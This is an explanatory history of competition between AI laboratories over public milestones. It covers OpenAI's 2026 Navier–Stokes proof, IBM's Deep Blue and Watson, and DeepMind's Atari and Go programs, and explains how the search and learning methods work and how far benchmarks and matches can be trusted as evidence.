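# How AI laboratories set, chase and manage competitive milestones

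## What milestone competition is and why laboratories enter it

In milestone competition, organisations that build artificial intelligence (AI) choose projects because a rival has just done something impressive or is about to. Targets have included chess and Go champions, a television quiz, video games, standard tests of AI systems and, most recently, famous open problems in mathematics.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, provided a brief example of milestone competition in September 2026. On 1 September, its staff heard a rumour that somebody had resolved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, mathematical problems that have each carried a $1 million prize since 2000. They set a new internal system to work on every Millennium problem still open and a few other problems. About 88 hours later, they had a solution to one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.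 In an account quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026) in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, OpenAI says it started because of the rumours and a jump in its internal model's performance. OpenAI later realised that the rumours concerned work by Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, an employee of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic.

A milestone is a publicly recognisable result that a laboratory sets as a goal, or answers when a rival reaches it. A demonstration project is one whose planned output is a public show of what a system can do, rather than a paper or a product. (Many demonstration projects produce a paper anyway, but the show comes first in the planning.)

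A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare AI systems. According to *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (2025), early benchmarks mostly timed hardware, whereas modern ones also compare the accuracy of software and the resources it consumes. Developers like benchmarks because they are cheap and quick enough to run repeatedly during a model's training. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) explains that the model with the best score on a benchmark generally earns the label "state of the art". It loses first place when another model scores higher, and the change is visible on leaderboards, which are public rankings of systems by benchmark score or users' votes.

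### The organisations and their tools

A handful of organisations account for most of the history:

- IBM, the American computer company, built the chess machine Deep Blue and the quiz-show machine Watson.
- DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, built the Go program AlphaGo.
- Google Brain was Google's in-house AI group until Google merged it with DeepMind in 2023.
- Facebook, now Meta, has run its own AI research laboratory, FAIR, since 2013.
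- OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit, with Elon Musk and Sam Altman among its founders.
- Microsoft supplied OpenAI with discounted computing power and later became a major investor in it.
- Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, makes the Claude models.
- xAI is the competitor to OpenAI that Musk started in 2023.

Laboratories pursue milestones largely with compute, the processors and running time used to train or run an AI system. Most of the processors are GPUs, chips that carry out many simple calculations at once. In a June 2017 email to Musk, Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who led much of its research, wrote that compute can be used to run one big experiment quickly or many experiments side by side. He attributed 95% of progress to the first use. OpenAI (2024) published the email during its legal dispute with Musk. If Sutskever was right, a laboratory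 that spreads its processors over many projects wastes most of them, so laboratories have a technical reason as well as a publicity reason to concentrate on a few large targets.

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring the outcomes of its actions and making the actions that led to high scores more likely. This requires an enormous number of attempts and a score that takes little computation, and games offer both. Self-play is reinforcement learning in which the system plays against copies of itself. The opponent improves as the learner does, so the games never become hopeless or trivial. Sutskever described the attraction as getting "something out of nothing", because simple rules can require very complex strategy and nobody has to supply examples of it.

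A language model is trained to predict text and can then answer questions, write code and reason in words. Developers often train it further by reinforcement learning, for instance by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. They can also run it as an agent, which works through a long task in many steps. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI ran 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes effort and checked the result in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof.

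### Five decisions

In every such project, somebody has to choose the target, assign people and compute, set a date, agree on the rules of the test, and decide what to announce. The same person rarely makes all five decisions, and who makes which varies considerably between laboratories.

A funder may ask for a milestone without specifying one. In February 2016, before OpenAI's project on the video game Dota 2, Musk asked only that the company achieve something significant within six to nine months. Research leads turn such requests into specific feats. In a June 2017 update, Sutskever promised at least one of three tricks with a robot hand within six months: solving a Rubik's cube single-handed, spinning a pen, or rotating a pair of Chinese balls. A team may also take its target from a rival. OpenAI's staff did this in September 2026 on the basis of a rumour, and because it was vague, they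 tried all the open Millennium problems at once.

Laboratories usually staff milestone projects with their own people but often get compute from outside, which gives outsiders influence over which milestones they pursue. Some get it from a parent company. Sutskever estimated in July 2017 that DeepMind allotted each researcher 50 GPUs for ordinary work and had rented 5,000 from Google Brain for AlphaGo, a hundred times as many. His figures are rough, since he worked for a competitor and was repeating what he had heard. OpenAI had no parent company and depended on a supplier. Under a 2016 deal, it paid Microsoft $0.24 per GPU hour against a list price of $1.15, according to trial documents in PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all-in on OpenAI now*. When Altman asked for far more compute in 2017, Microsoft's executives estimated a loss of about $150 million and balked. A supplier that a laboratory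 depends on this much has close to a veto over its choice of milestone.

Deadlines for milestones tend to come from outside events, such as a tournament, a conference or a rival's expected announcement. Research leads also promise dates to their funders, and those promises deserve skepticism. In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk that by the end of August OpenAI would "completely solve" adversarial examples, which are inputs with small alterations that cause a system to misclassify them. The problem remained unsolved years after that deadline.

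The rules set who or what the system faces, what information it receives, how many attempts it gets and what counts as success. Benchmark designers write these rules in advance. In mathematics, the problem itself determines most of the rules. In a public match, the laboratory, the players and the organisers negotiate much more of them, and a funder may join in, as Musk did when he suggested an opponent for the Dota 2 system. A laboratory that writes its own rules can pick ones that its system already satisfies.

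The last of the five includes deciding whether, when and to whom to release a system or result. Under Altman's November 2015 plan for OpenAI, the bylaws would require the board's consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. Rivalry can also affect who is listed as an author. In September 2026 OpenAI offered to wait for Buckmaster to publish, or to let him write the paper about OpenAI's result, but it would not accept Alpöge as a co-author because of his employer. The following month OpenAI had hundreds more results to release, and this time it sought advice first. Its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes consulting an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton on how to publish them.

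### Gains and costs

In 2016, Musk gave recruitment as the reason. He wanted a result big enough for "key talent around the world" to take notice, and he did not think it had to be a great breakthrough. Milestones can also help laboratories attract money. A few weeks after OpenAI's first public Dota 2 win, in August 2017, Altman asked Microsoft for a partnership that would need about $300 million of compute at list prices. Milestones can also raise a laboratory's standing. When DeepMind announced in January 2016 that its program had beaten a professional Go player, the work made the cover of *Nature*. Business Insider's *Google's British AI startup beat Facebook in the race* (2016) reports that more than 200 media titles covered it.

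A public win also has scientific value because it is evidence that a method works, and it can persuade the laboratory's own staff to put more compute behind that method. In July 2017, Sutskever listed what OpenAI needed to build safe AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly human breadth of ability), and he put having the best AI results each year first. On that view, a laboratory needs impressive results to stay in the field, and one that declines to compete for them loses the money and people its other work depends on. The argument is weakest when a laboratory learns little it can reuse from reaching a milestone.

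But chasing milestones also displaces other research. Sutskever expected that the full version of Dota 2 would force OpenAI to run fewer experiments, each at least ten times larger. He had also heard that heavy use of neural networks at Google Brain used up the quotas of researchers at DeepMind. The competition may also harm people outside the laboratories. Leading mathematicians warned in September 2026 that treating problem-solving as a benchmark harms the understanding that mathematics aims for, according to heise online's *Spitzen-Mathematiker warnen vor KI-Wettlauf um Beweise* (2026).

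Safety testing checks a system for dangerous abilities or harmful behaviour before release. It takes time, and a release date chosen to match a rival's may leave less time for it. If each competitor cuts its safety effort because the others might, all end up worse off. Economists and others have studied this situation, known as a race to the bottom, in formal models. The risk depends heavily on the kind of milestone. A laboratory can publish a proof or play a match without releasing the system, as OpenAI did with Navier–Stokes. When the milestone is a product launch, a laboratory can gain days on a rival by shortening its testing.

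A laboratory can also damage its credibility while winning the race. Buckmaster said that he and Alpöge had put all their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and that he got no answer when he asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on them. OpenAI replied publicly that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the work before its release. It added that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) appeared on the day of the announcement. That November, rumours spread over the Thanksgiving weekend that Anthropic could break the encryption behind everyday internet traffic. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the actual result was an attack on a little-used encryption algorithm, and the attack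 would need a quantum computer with more quantum bits than the known universe has atoms. Benjamin Recht of the University of California, Berkeley, accused the company of irresponsibly letting the rumours spread.

### General methods and task-specific engineering

A milestone's value as evidence depends on how the laboratory reached it. A milestone tests a general method if the same technique would work, with little change, on tasks its builders did not have in mind. Task-specific engineering builds knowledge of one task into the system through hand-written rules, special hardware or training data that resembles the test. Most projects contain some of each, so it is useful to ask how much of the performance would carry over to a different task.

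Benchmark scores are a poor measure of a model's general ability. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that sustained optimisation can often achieve a goal defined by a benchmark, but a high score indicates wider ability only under two conditions. The model must not have trained on the benchmark's data, since it could then repeat answers it had already seen. It must also have learned the concepts the benchmark was meant to measure, rather than a shortcut that gives the same answers. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a model has trained on the benchmark's data. Under the benchmark lottery hypothesis, a small change in the choice of tasks can also reorder the rankings substantially. Benchmark designers have generally done too little to show what their tests measure. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, about half of the papers discussed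 the validity of their test and nearly all had at least one weakness. The review covered mainly academic benchmarks, so its findings may not apply to the tests that companies build for themselves.

An AI program cannot prepare for a match against a human champion by memorising the answers, but a few games test it against only a small part of what an opponent might do. In July 2017 OpenAI's Dota 2 program beat a player ranked in the top 30 in North America, but people could still exploit it by "playing weirdly".

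Results on many problems are better evidence of a model's general ability than a single success. For its October 2026 release, OpenAI gave an internal model about 4,000 open mathematical problems and published results on 372 of them. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note in *On mass-produced math* that each result took on average about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro compute, far too little to run 10,000 agents. Task-specific engineering probably doesn't explain results across most areas of mathematics with so little compute. OpenAI also disclosed how many problems it posed, so readers can calculate that the model produced something publishable on roughly 9% of them. A laboratory that announces a single success need not mention how many other targets it missed.

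### Evidence about motives

Judging whether a laboratory was really responding to a rival requires knowing what happened inside it, and the best evidence of that has come out through litigation, in which the parties choose what to show. OpenAI published its 2016 and 2017 emails to argue that Musk himself had wanted a for-profit company, but the text directly after his request for a significant result is redacted. PC Gamer's *Remember when OpenAI beat humans in Dota 2?* bases its account of Musk telephoning Microsoft's chief executive for cheap compute on "proposed findings of fact", which are what Musk's lawyers wanted the court to find. The two sides have also fought over a private diary kept by OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, which Musk's filing quotes and OpenAI addressed in its response, *The truth Elon left out*.

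An email is good evidence of what one person told another and when, but weaker evidence of the writer's motives, particularly when the writer wants money from the reader. Third parties have less to gain, but they may only be guessing. In the Microsoft emails, one executive, Harry Shum, speculated that DeepMind might have influenced Altman's interest in beating human champions. His colleague Eric Horvitz thought the Dota 2 work served Musk's wish to show why people should worry about AI.

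Memoirs and authorised histories are slanted because they are written years later, from a single viewpoint, and usually by someone with a reputation to protect. Leaks appear sooner but are often anonymous. Business Insider wrote in 2016, without naming a source, that Facebook "may have gotten wind" of DeepMind's Go announcement and rushed out an update to a paper of its own, typos included. The Guardian's pseudonymous columnist HAL 90210 (2016), in *No Go*, noted that Facebook's paper was an updated version of one from November 2015, and that Mark Zuckerberg posted a link to it on the day of DeepMind's news. Those facts are easy to confirm, but they don't establish whether anyone at Facebook knew about the announcement in advance.

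Two laboratories can release the same result within hours of each other without one reacting to the other. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic released a proof that two classes of algebraic problem, VP and VNP, are different, which settled a conjecture from 1979. OpenAI released its own proof a few hours later. The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that, from a first look, the two proofs seemed to use similar techniques. The short gap is consistent with OpenAI having a finished proof and publishing it once Anthropic had gone first, or with the two teams finishing at about the same time. The evidence of a reaction is much stronger in the Navier–Stokes case, because OpenAI itself said that a rumour had prompted it to start, even though the admission was bound to feed the dispute over credit.

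## IBM's chess and quiz-show machines, 1989 to 2011

Two graduate researchers chose IBM's first famous milestone before they joined the company. Feng-hsiung Hsu began building chess machines as a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, and in 1988 his team's Deep Thought became the first computer to beat a grandmaster in a tournament. According to the encyclopedia article *Deep Blue (chess computer)*, he and Murray Campbell joined IBM Research after Hsu finished his doctorate in 1989, to continue building a machine that could defeat a world champion. A third colleague soon left for finance, and the programmer Joseph Hoane replaced him.

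The core team stayed at about three people, who spent much of their time on hardware. The new chess chip took more than three years to design and had over a million transistors, compared with about six months and 36,000 transistors for Deep Thought's chip. The world champion, Garry Kasparov, beat the first version of Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996. *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips* (Hsu, 1999) describes how the team made a major revision of the chip for the rematch and put 480 copies of it into an IBM supercomputer. On 11 May 1997 Kasparov resigned the sixth game after 19 moves, and Deep Blue won the match 3.5–2.5.

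IBM dismantled Deep Blue right after the second match. The company had little to gain from a third, since it could only lose a title it already held. The historian Nathan Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, points out that six games were too few even to give Deep Blue a chess rating. He adds that its workings were never revealed to researchers' satisfaction. That is only partly fair, because Hsu published the design of the chips, and Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) described the whole system and the reasons behind it. But nobody outside IBM could run the machine to check how well it played. By the time the 2001 paper appeared, two of its three authors worked for other companies.

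### How Deep Blue chose a move

In principle, a computer could play perfect chess by listing every sequence of moves to the end of the game, then working backwards. But with about 38 legal moves per turn and 84 turns in a typical master game, there are more than 10^130 sequences. A program therefore has to stop early and estimate which side is ahead. It uses an evaluation function, a formula that gives each position a number, positive if White is ahead and negative if Black is. A simple one counts 1 point for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen, then adjusts for where the pieces are.

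The program works back from these numbers using a procedure called minimax. Suppose White has two possible moves. After the first, Black's replies lead to positions worth +3 and −1. After the second, they lead to +1 and 0. Black will always choose the lower number, so the first move is worth −1 and the second is worth 0, and White should play the second. The program repeats this calculation at every level of the tree. A shortcut called alpha–beta pruning saves much of this work. Once the program has calculated that the second move guarantees 0, it can reject the first as soon as it finds the reply worth −1.

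Deep Blue evaluated about 200 million positions per second and looked six to eight moves ahead on average. Any search of limited depth can miss a disaster just beyond its limit, so the team worked hard on search extensions, which follow selected lines further than the rest. Hsu originally wanted to see what a thousandfold increase in speed would do for a machine like Belle, an earlier computer champion. Over time, chess knowledge became more important to the design. The team tried to build every evaluation term from the chess books into the chip, and added terms for the known weaknesses of chess computers.

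Very little of IBM's chess technology was useful for anything else. The chips could generate chess moves and score chess positions, and the machine also drew on a database of grandmaster games. Minimax is a general method, but it dates from the 1950s and only suits problems with exact rules, a manageable number of options and a quick way to score an unfinished position. It was of little use even in Go, which has far more possible moves at each turn. In 2011, a few years before AlphaGo, the best Go programs still played like advanced amateurs.

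### Chess as a model organism

AI researchers had long defended their interest in chess by comparing it with *Drosophila*, the fruit fly that geneticists use as a simple, standard test subject. The Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod made the comparison in 1965 to justify the expensive computer time he was spending on the game. Ensmenger uses the same comparison to criticise the focus on chess. The choice of fruit flies encouraged geneticists to study how traits are inherited and to neglect embryology. In his view, chess likewise drew AI towards deep search and away from questions that might have produced more theory.

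His argument starts with a 1950 paper in which the mathematician Claude Shannon distinguished two approaches. A program could examine all moves to a fixed depth or pick out a few promising lines, as strong human players do. Shannon preferred the selective approach but described only the exhaustive one in detail. Exhaustive search was easy to program, tolerated errors, and improved automatically with faster computers. After an exhaustive program won the first American computer championships in the early 1970s, programmers almost completely abandoned selective search.

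Computer chess also lost its original scientific aim. In 1958 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had valued chess programs only as attempts to simulate human thought. Human players turned out to rely on recognising patterns and rarely look more than one or two moves ahead, so a machine that searches millions of positions reveals little about how they think. In 1997 John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, complained that the field had acted like geneticists who spent decades breeding flies for racing, which would have produced some science but mostly "very fast fruit flies".

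Defenders of chess reply that it made progress measurable, because tournament players have numerical ratings and a program that plays them can earn one too. An article in the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's proposes using these ratings to measure how far AI is from its goals. Ensmenger accepts much of this. Researchers working on language or deduction had no comparable number, and steady progress in chess was valuable in the 1970s, when a critical British report led to cuts in AI funding.

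The reply is correct, but it doesn't answer his main point. Ratings measure how well a program plays chess, and they favored exhaustive search, the method least likely to help with other problems. Faster hardware raised the ratings of programs that used it, even when nobody had a new idea.

Ensmenger is less convincing about AI as a whole. The survey *Computer Chess and Search* describes a playoff victory by Belle as perhaps the best evidence that deeper search makes up for missing knowledge, but adds that AI researchers did not readily accept this. If they resisted the idea, chess can't have pulled them very far towards search. The survey also explains that the makers of another champion, Cray Blitz, started with selective search and found that the time saved was often not worth the risk. Ensmenger relies on the history of chess programs and on critics' complaints, and gives no figures for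 how many researchers or how much money chess took from other work. His evidence shows that tournaments narrowed computer chess, but not whether the rest of AI would have advanced faster without them.

### The Jeopardy! challenge

IBM's next milestone was an attempt to repeat its own success rather than a response to a rival. Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010) write in *Building Watson* that IBM Research wanted a challenge that would match the scientific and popular interest of Deep Blue but be clearly relevant to the company's business. It chose *Jeopardy!*, an American television quiz in which three contestants race to buzz in and answer cryptic clues, and lose money for wrong answers.

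Accounts differ on who proposed that IBM build a machine to play *Jeopardy!* IBM's *Watson, ‘Jeopardy!’ champion* says that project leader David Ferrucci pitched the idea to his bosses in 2006. Time's *10 Questions for IBM's Watson* traces it to 2004, when a research manager named Charles Lickel saw diners leave their tables to watch Ken Jennings, who went on to win 74 games in a row. Ferrucci (2013) supports the earlier date, even though he had the most to gain from claiming the idea. He recalls that senior executives had been shopping the project around the company for several years. Lickel therefore probably deserves the credit.

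Most of the resistance to the Watson project came from IBM's scientists. Holloway's *IBM Watson* reports that the company rejected Lickel's first proposal, and that Paul Horn, the executive who backed it a year later, struggled to find anyone to lead it. Ferrucci volunteered, and at the end of 2006 his group carried out a feasibility study and estimated that the project would take three to five years. Senior executives approved it. Many researchers still preferred small projects that produced regular papers, and Ferrucci recruited about a dozen of them through individual conversations. The team later grew to 25. He moved the people working on algorithms into a single room without cubicles, and a few who could not adjust left. In an interview for Aventine's *And the winner is…Watson!*, he said that he had asked researchers with doctorates not to publish for four years, a serious risk to their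 careers.

### Measuring the distance to human winners

A contestant has to know when to stay silent, so the team used two measures instead of the share of all clues answered correctly. "Percent answered" is the share of clues the system chooses to answer, and precision is the share of those answers that are right. The system gives each answer a confidence score and responds only above a threshold, so raising the threshold usually means fewer answers and higher precision.

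Good confidence estimates matter as much as knowledge. Ferrucci and colleagues compare two hypothetical systems that each get 40% of all clues right. One identifies exactly which of its answers are correct, so if it answers only half the clues, it gets 80% of those right. The other can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, so its accuracy on the clues it attempts stays at 40% however few it answers.

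To set the target, the team analysed nearly 2,000 past games. Winners typically answered 40% to 50% of the clues and got 85% to 95% of those right. Jennings averaged 62% and 92%. IBM's existing question-answering system, which four people had spent six years developing, got only 13% right when it answered every clue. By the end of 2008 the new system, Watson, could answer 70% of clues and get 70% of those right, but it needed two hours per clue on one processor. Spreading the work over 2,500 processor cores cut this to a few seconds, and the share of answers it got right rose to about 85%. The comparison somewhat favoured Watson because, unlike the human winners, it did not have to beat two opponents to the buzzer in these tests.

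The team used the fixed target to choose between ideas. It ran more than 5,500 experiments in three years and pursued techniques that improved the whole system's performance. Many methods from published papers had little effect once the team combined them with everything else. The target could also mislead the team. When one scientist sorted the test clues by date, the team found that Watson did worse on recent ones, because the show's writers had made the clues more playful. Ferrucci dated the change to 2002 in his written account, but to the mid-1980s in the later Aventine interview.

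Watson's method was more general than Deep Blue's. It combined more than 100 techniques for analysing text, finding candidate answers and weighing evidence, and few of them were specific to the quiz. In a 2008 experiment the team tried it on plainer factual questions from a standard research test. Its accuracy rose from about 35% to above 60% after a few weeks of adaptation, higher than that of older systems built for the test. This is good evidence that the method transferred to other factual questions with short answers that someone can look up.

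### The 2011 match

IBM and the show's producers negotiated rules that excluded clues with pictures or sound and clues that needed spoken instructions. The producers also wanted Watson to press a physical buzzer, for fairness, according to eCampus News' *Game-show challenge puts artificial intelligence to the test* (2011). Watson could still press it within 10 milliseconds when confident, and in one round it was first on 24 of 30 clues. The result therefore partly reflected reaction speed.

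The match took place on 14 January 2011 at IBM's laboratory, on a set with the Watson logo on the floor. Ferrucci put Watson's chance of losing at 25% to 28%. Watson finished with $77,147, against $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Brad Rutter, another champion. The match was closer than this margin suggests, because Watson secured its win only late in the final game, when it found the last Daily Double, a hidden clue that lets the player who finds it bet everything they have. Jennings said that he and Rutter had each beaten Watson the day before. Ferrucci and colleagues had already warned that a few games could not give a statistically meaningful measure of Watson's ability to answer questions. Their results on thousands of unseen clues are much better evidence of that ability.

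### Selling Watson to hospitals

The day after the win, IBM advertised that it was exploring uses for Watson in health care, finance, law and academia. Ferrucci had told colleagues that the machine was built for a trivia game and might fail a reading test for seven-year-olds. "It wasn't the marketing message," he told Lohr (2021) in *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson?*. Customers wanted a Watson of their own, and IBM had little to sell them. Meanwhile, Ferrucci was resisting pressure to split his team among other projects.

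IBM's managers made cancer their first large medical target. Martin Kohn, a former chief medical scientist at IBM Research, had suggested narrow trials instead, such as predicting whether a patient would react badly to a particular drug. He says he was told he didn't understand.

The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, an early partner, wanted a system that would read patients' records and recommend treatment. Watson struggled with doctors' notes and abbreviations, and it could not access data in the new records system the hospital later adopted. Poor management also contributed to the project's failure, and MD Anderson abandoned it in 2016. A University of Texas audit cited in Becker's Hospital Review's *MD Anderson may sever IBM Watson partnership* put the cost at more than $62.1 million. The audit examined purchasing procedures, so it is better evidence of the cost than of how well the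 technology worked.

The product IBM did sell, Watson for Oncology, had a more basic problem. *Jeopardy!* had supplied thousands of old clues with known answers, but doctors often disagree about the right cancer treatment, and for many cases no good trial exists. IBM had doctors at one New York hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering, teach the system which treatments they preferred, so it learned from their preferences and not from whether patients survived.

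*IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a 2017 investigation published in Scientific American, found that most studies of the product measured how often it agreed with local doctors. Agreement was as high as 96% for some cancers in some countries, but about 33% at a Danish hospital, which decided not to buy it. Even perfect agreement would not have shown that patients did better. IBM, whose revenue had fallen for 21 quarters in a row, had sold the system to hospitals around the world without a clinical trial. A former IBM health executive defended this by comparing Watson to a parachute, whose value is obvious without a trial. The comparison is weak because doctors in other countries often rejected Watson's advice.

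By 2018 more than a dozen partners and clients had stopped or reduced their cancer projects, according to the trade magazine MM+M. IBM spent over $4 billion acquiring health-data companies, and by 2021 it was considering selling the whole health business. A project at the University of North Carolina was better suited to Watson, which searched thousands of research papers for treatments linked to a patient's gene mutations and sometimes found options that doctors might have missed. IBM discontinued the resulting product at the end of 2020. It kept using the language technology behind the quiz win in Watson Assistant, which companies use to answer customers' routine questions.

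## DeepMind, Facebook and the game of Go, 2013 to 2017

In December 2013, while IBM was trying to sell Watson to hospitals, DeepMind presented a program that had taught itself to play seven Atari video games. The company was three years old, with about 50 researchers and no product. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had been a chess prodigy and a games designer before he took a doctorate in neuroscience. Much of what outsiders know about his decisions comes from Sebastian Mallaby's biography *The Infinity Machine*. Hassabis gave Mallaby over thirty hours of interviews, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' 2026 page about the book. Mallaby also interviewed rivals and an estranged co-founder, so the book doesn't rely only on Hassabis's account.

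The Atari program, DQN (short for deep Q-network), received only the screen's pixels and the score. It beat earlier methods at six of the seven games and human experts at three, according to tianpan.co (2026), an unofficial summary of Mallaby's book. DQN was much better evidence of a general method than Deep Blue, because DeepMind used the same design for every game, while Deep Blue's chips could only play chess.

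DQN used a neural network to estimate how many points each possible action would eventually bring. After every action, it compared the estimate with a target:

target = points just earned + γ × (best estimate for the next screen)

The discount γ is slightly below 1, so later points count for less. Suppose an action earns 1 point, the best estimate for the next screen is 10, and γ is 0.99. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9. If the network had predicted 9, training raises that prediction. Earlier attempts to combine neural networks with reinforcement learning had often been unstable, partly because consecutive screens are almost identical and the network kept overwriting what it had learned. DeepMind addressed this with experience replay, in which the program stored its past experiences and trained on random samples of them, so that each sample mixed moments from different times.

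### Why Hassabis chose games

In a Stanford Graduate School of Business interview (2026), Hassabis called games "the perfect proving ground for testing out algorithmic ideas". Games offer the practice and clear scores that reinforcement learning needs, as well as a human standard to compare a program with. They also come in a rough order of difficulty. *AlphaGo* (Silver and Hassabis, 2016), which announced DeepMind's Go program, listed the games that computers had already mastered: noughts and crosses in 1952, checkers in 1994, chess in 1997, *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and then DeepMind's own Atari results. The public already understood this list, and Go was the obvious next entry.

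Hassabis also had a personal reason to want results that were hard to dispute, such as a score or the outcome of a match. His first company, the games studio Elixir, had promised to simulate a whole country with about a million individual citizens. Its engineers learned not to tell him what they couldn't do, and after five years they shipped a game set in one city. "You can actually over-inspire people," he said later.

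DeepMind was already in talks with Google before it presented its Atari work in December, but the work gave buyers a concrete result to assess. Google bought the company in January 2014 for about $650 million. Facebook had also wanted to buy it. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*, Mallaby described how Hassabis tested Mark Zuckerberg over dinner by bringing up augmented reality and 3D printing. Zuckerberg was as enthusiastic about those as about AI, and Hassabis decided that Zuckerberg didn't understand what he was bidding for.

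Accounts differ on how Facebook's offer for DeepMind compared with Google's. *Book review*, a discussion of Mallaby's biography, reports that Facebook offered more money, while tianpan.co describes a lower share price with large bonuses for the founders. Both could be true from Hassabis's point of view. He chose Google mainly because it could supply enough compute, which DeepMind later used for Go.

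### How AlphaGo chose a move

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory. A player has about 250 legal moves on a typical turn, several times as many as in chess. Judging a position is an even bigger obstacle for a program, because Go has no equivalent of counting pawns and queens. Jonathan Schaeffer, a computer scientist who specialises in games, told Scientific American that a small amount of knowledge is enough for a strong chess program, but "in Go you can't".

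By 2014 the best Go programs relied on Monte Carlo tree search. To judge a position, a program using this method plays many quick, partly random games from it to the end and counts its wins, spending more time on moves that have done well so far. The method had brought Go programs to the level of strong amateurs. That year Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the best programs, predicted that it would take another decade for a machine to beat a top professional without a head start.

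AlphaGo kept the tree search and added two neural networks. DeepMind trained the policy network on about 30 million positions from human games to predict which move a strong player would make, then improved it by self-play. It trained the value network on positions from self-play games to estimate who would win. The policy network reduced the number of moves the program had to examine, and the value network reduced how far ahead it had to look.

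In each step of the search, the program follows the move with the highest total of two numbers. In simplified form, the total is

Q + P / (1 + N)

where Q is the average result of the move so far, P is the probability that the policy network gives it, and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. Suppose move A has a probability of 0.6 and an average result of 0.50 after five tries. Its total is 0.50 + 0.6/6 = 0.60. Move B has a probability of only 0.3 and an average of 0.48 after one try, so its total is 0.48 + 0.3/2 = 0.63, and the search looks at B next. When the search reaches a new position, it combines the value network's estimate with the result of one quick game played to the end, and uses this to update Q for every move on the path. After thousands of repetitions, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often. The networks' first impressions therefore matter most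 early on, and the results of the search can overrule them.

### A private match in London

Like IBM's chess project, AlphaGo grew out of one researcher's earlier work. David Silver had co-founded Elixir with Hassabis, then left for a doctorate at the University of Alberta, where he helped develop the first master-level programs for Go on a small 9-by-9 board. According to Millicosm's *Book Review*, he also helped finish the Atari project. In December 2014 he and three others, including Ilya Sutskever, then at Google, published a paper on predicting expert Go moves with a neural network. The AlphaGo paper 13 months later had 20 authors, so DeepMind enlarged the team only after a small experiment had worked.

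In October 2015 DeepMind invited Fan Hui, the European champion, to play AlphaGo in private. Fan held the second-lowest of nine professional ranks, well below the world's best. AlphaGo won 5–0, the first time a program had beaten a professional on a full-sized board without a head start. According to Wikipedia, it ran on 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs. Fan told reporters that he had gone easy on the machine in the first game and got fierce once he started losing (Fortune, 2016). Fan also played AlphaGo in five faster, informal games and won two.

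DeepMind kept the result quiet for more than three months, until *Nature* published the paper on 27 January 2016. This let independent reviewers examine the work before the company made any public claim. It also kept everyone else working on Go from knowing how strong the program was.

### Facebook's program and the question of a race

Facebook's program, Darkforest, was largely the work of one employee, Yuandong Tian. He and Yan Zhu described it in *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* (2015). They trained a neural network to predict several upcoming moves instead of only the next one, then added Monte Carlo tree search. On the online server KGS, the network alone reached amateur 3 dan, a solid club player's rank. With search, it reached 5 dan, level with the best programs other than AlphaGo. Darkforest ran on one machine with four GPUs.

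Popular Science's *An Ancient Board Game Sparks New Rivalry Between Google and Facebook* reported that both companies used neural networks, but mentioned tree search only for Facebook. In fact AlphaGo used tree search too, and the main thing Darkforest lacked was a value network. The dated sources give this order of events:

- **31 August 2015.** Facebook's first bot began playing the public on KGS.
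- **October 2015.** AlphaGo beat Fan Hui in private.
- **Early November 2015.** *Wired* reported on Facebook's program. It was then only two or three months old, according to American Go E-Journal's *Facebook Tackles Go With “Deep Learning” AI* (2015).
- **25 November 2015.** All that outsiders knew of Google's effort was a hint from Hassabis about a surprise, wrote the Go software developer Anders Kierulf (2015), in *Go at Facebook*.
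- **December 2015.** *Wired* described the two companies as racing, and American Go E-Journal's *Google and Facebook Race to Solve Go* (2015) repeated it.
- **January 2016.** Darkforest came third in a monthly KGS tournament for programs.
- **26 January 2016, shortly before midnight in California.** Zuckerberg posted about Facebook's work on Go.
- **27 January 2016.** DeepMind announced its win over Fan.

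Zuckerberg's post came about twelve hours before the announcement, according to Guarino in *Google's A.I. Beats Facebook in Race to Win at the Ancient Game*. Reports differ on whether he posted the day before DeepMind's news or the same day, because it was already Wednesday morning in London when he posted. Guarino had "no doubt" that Zuckerberg knew what was coming, but offered no evidence beyond the timing. *Nature* shows papers to journalists in advance, and journalists ask rival experts for comment, so Facebook could easily have heard.

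Guarino also accused Zuckerberg of writing something he likely knew was wrong, which is less fair. The post, which the British Go Association kept a copy of as *Mark Zuckerberg (of Facebook natch) posts about Go*, describes Go as one of the last games in which the best human players could still beat the best programs. That was still defensible on the night he posted it, because Fan was not one of the best players and AlphaGo had not yet faced anyone who was.

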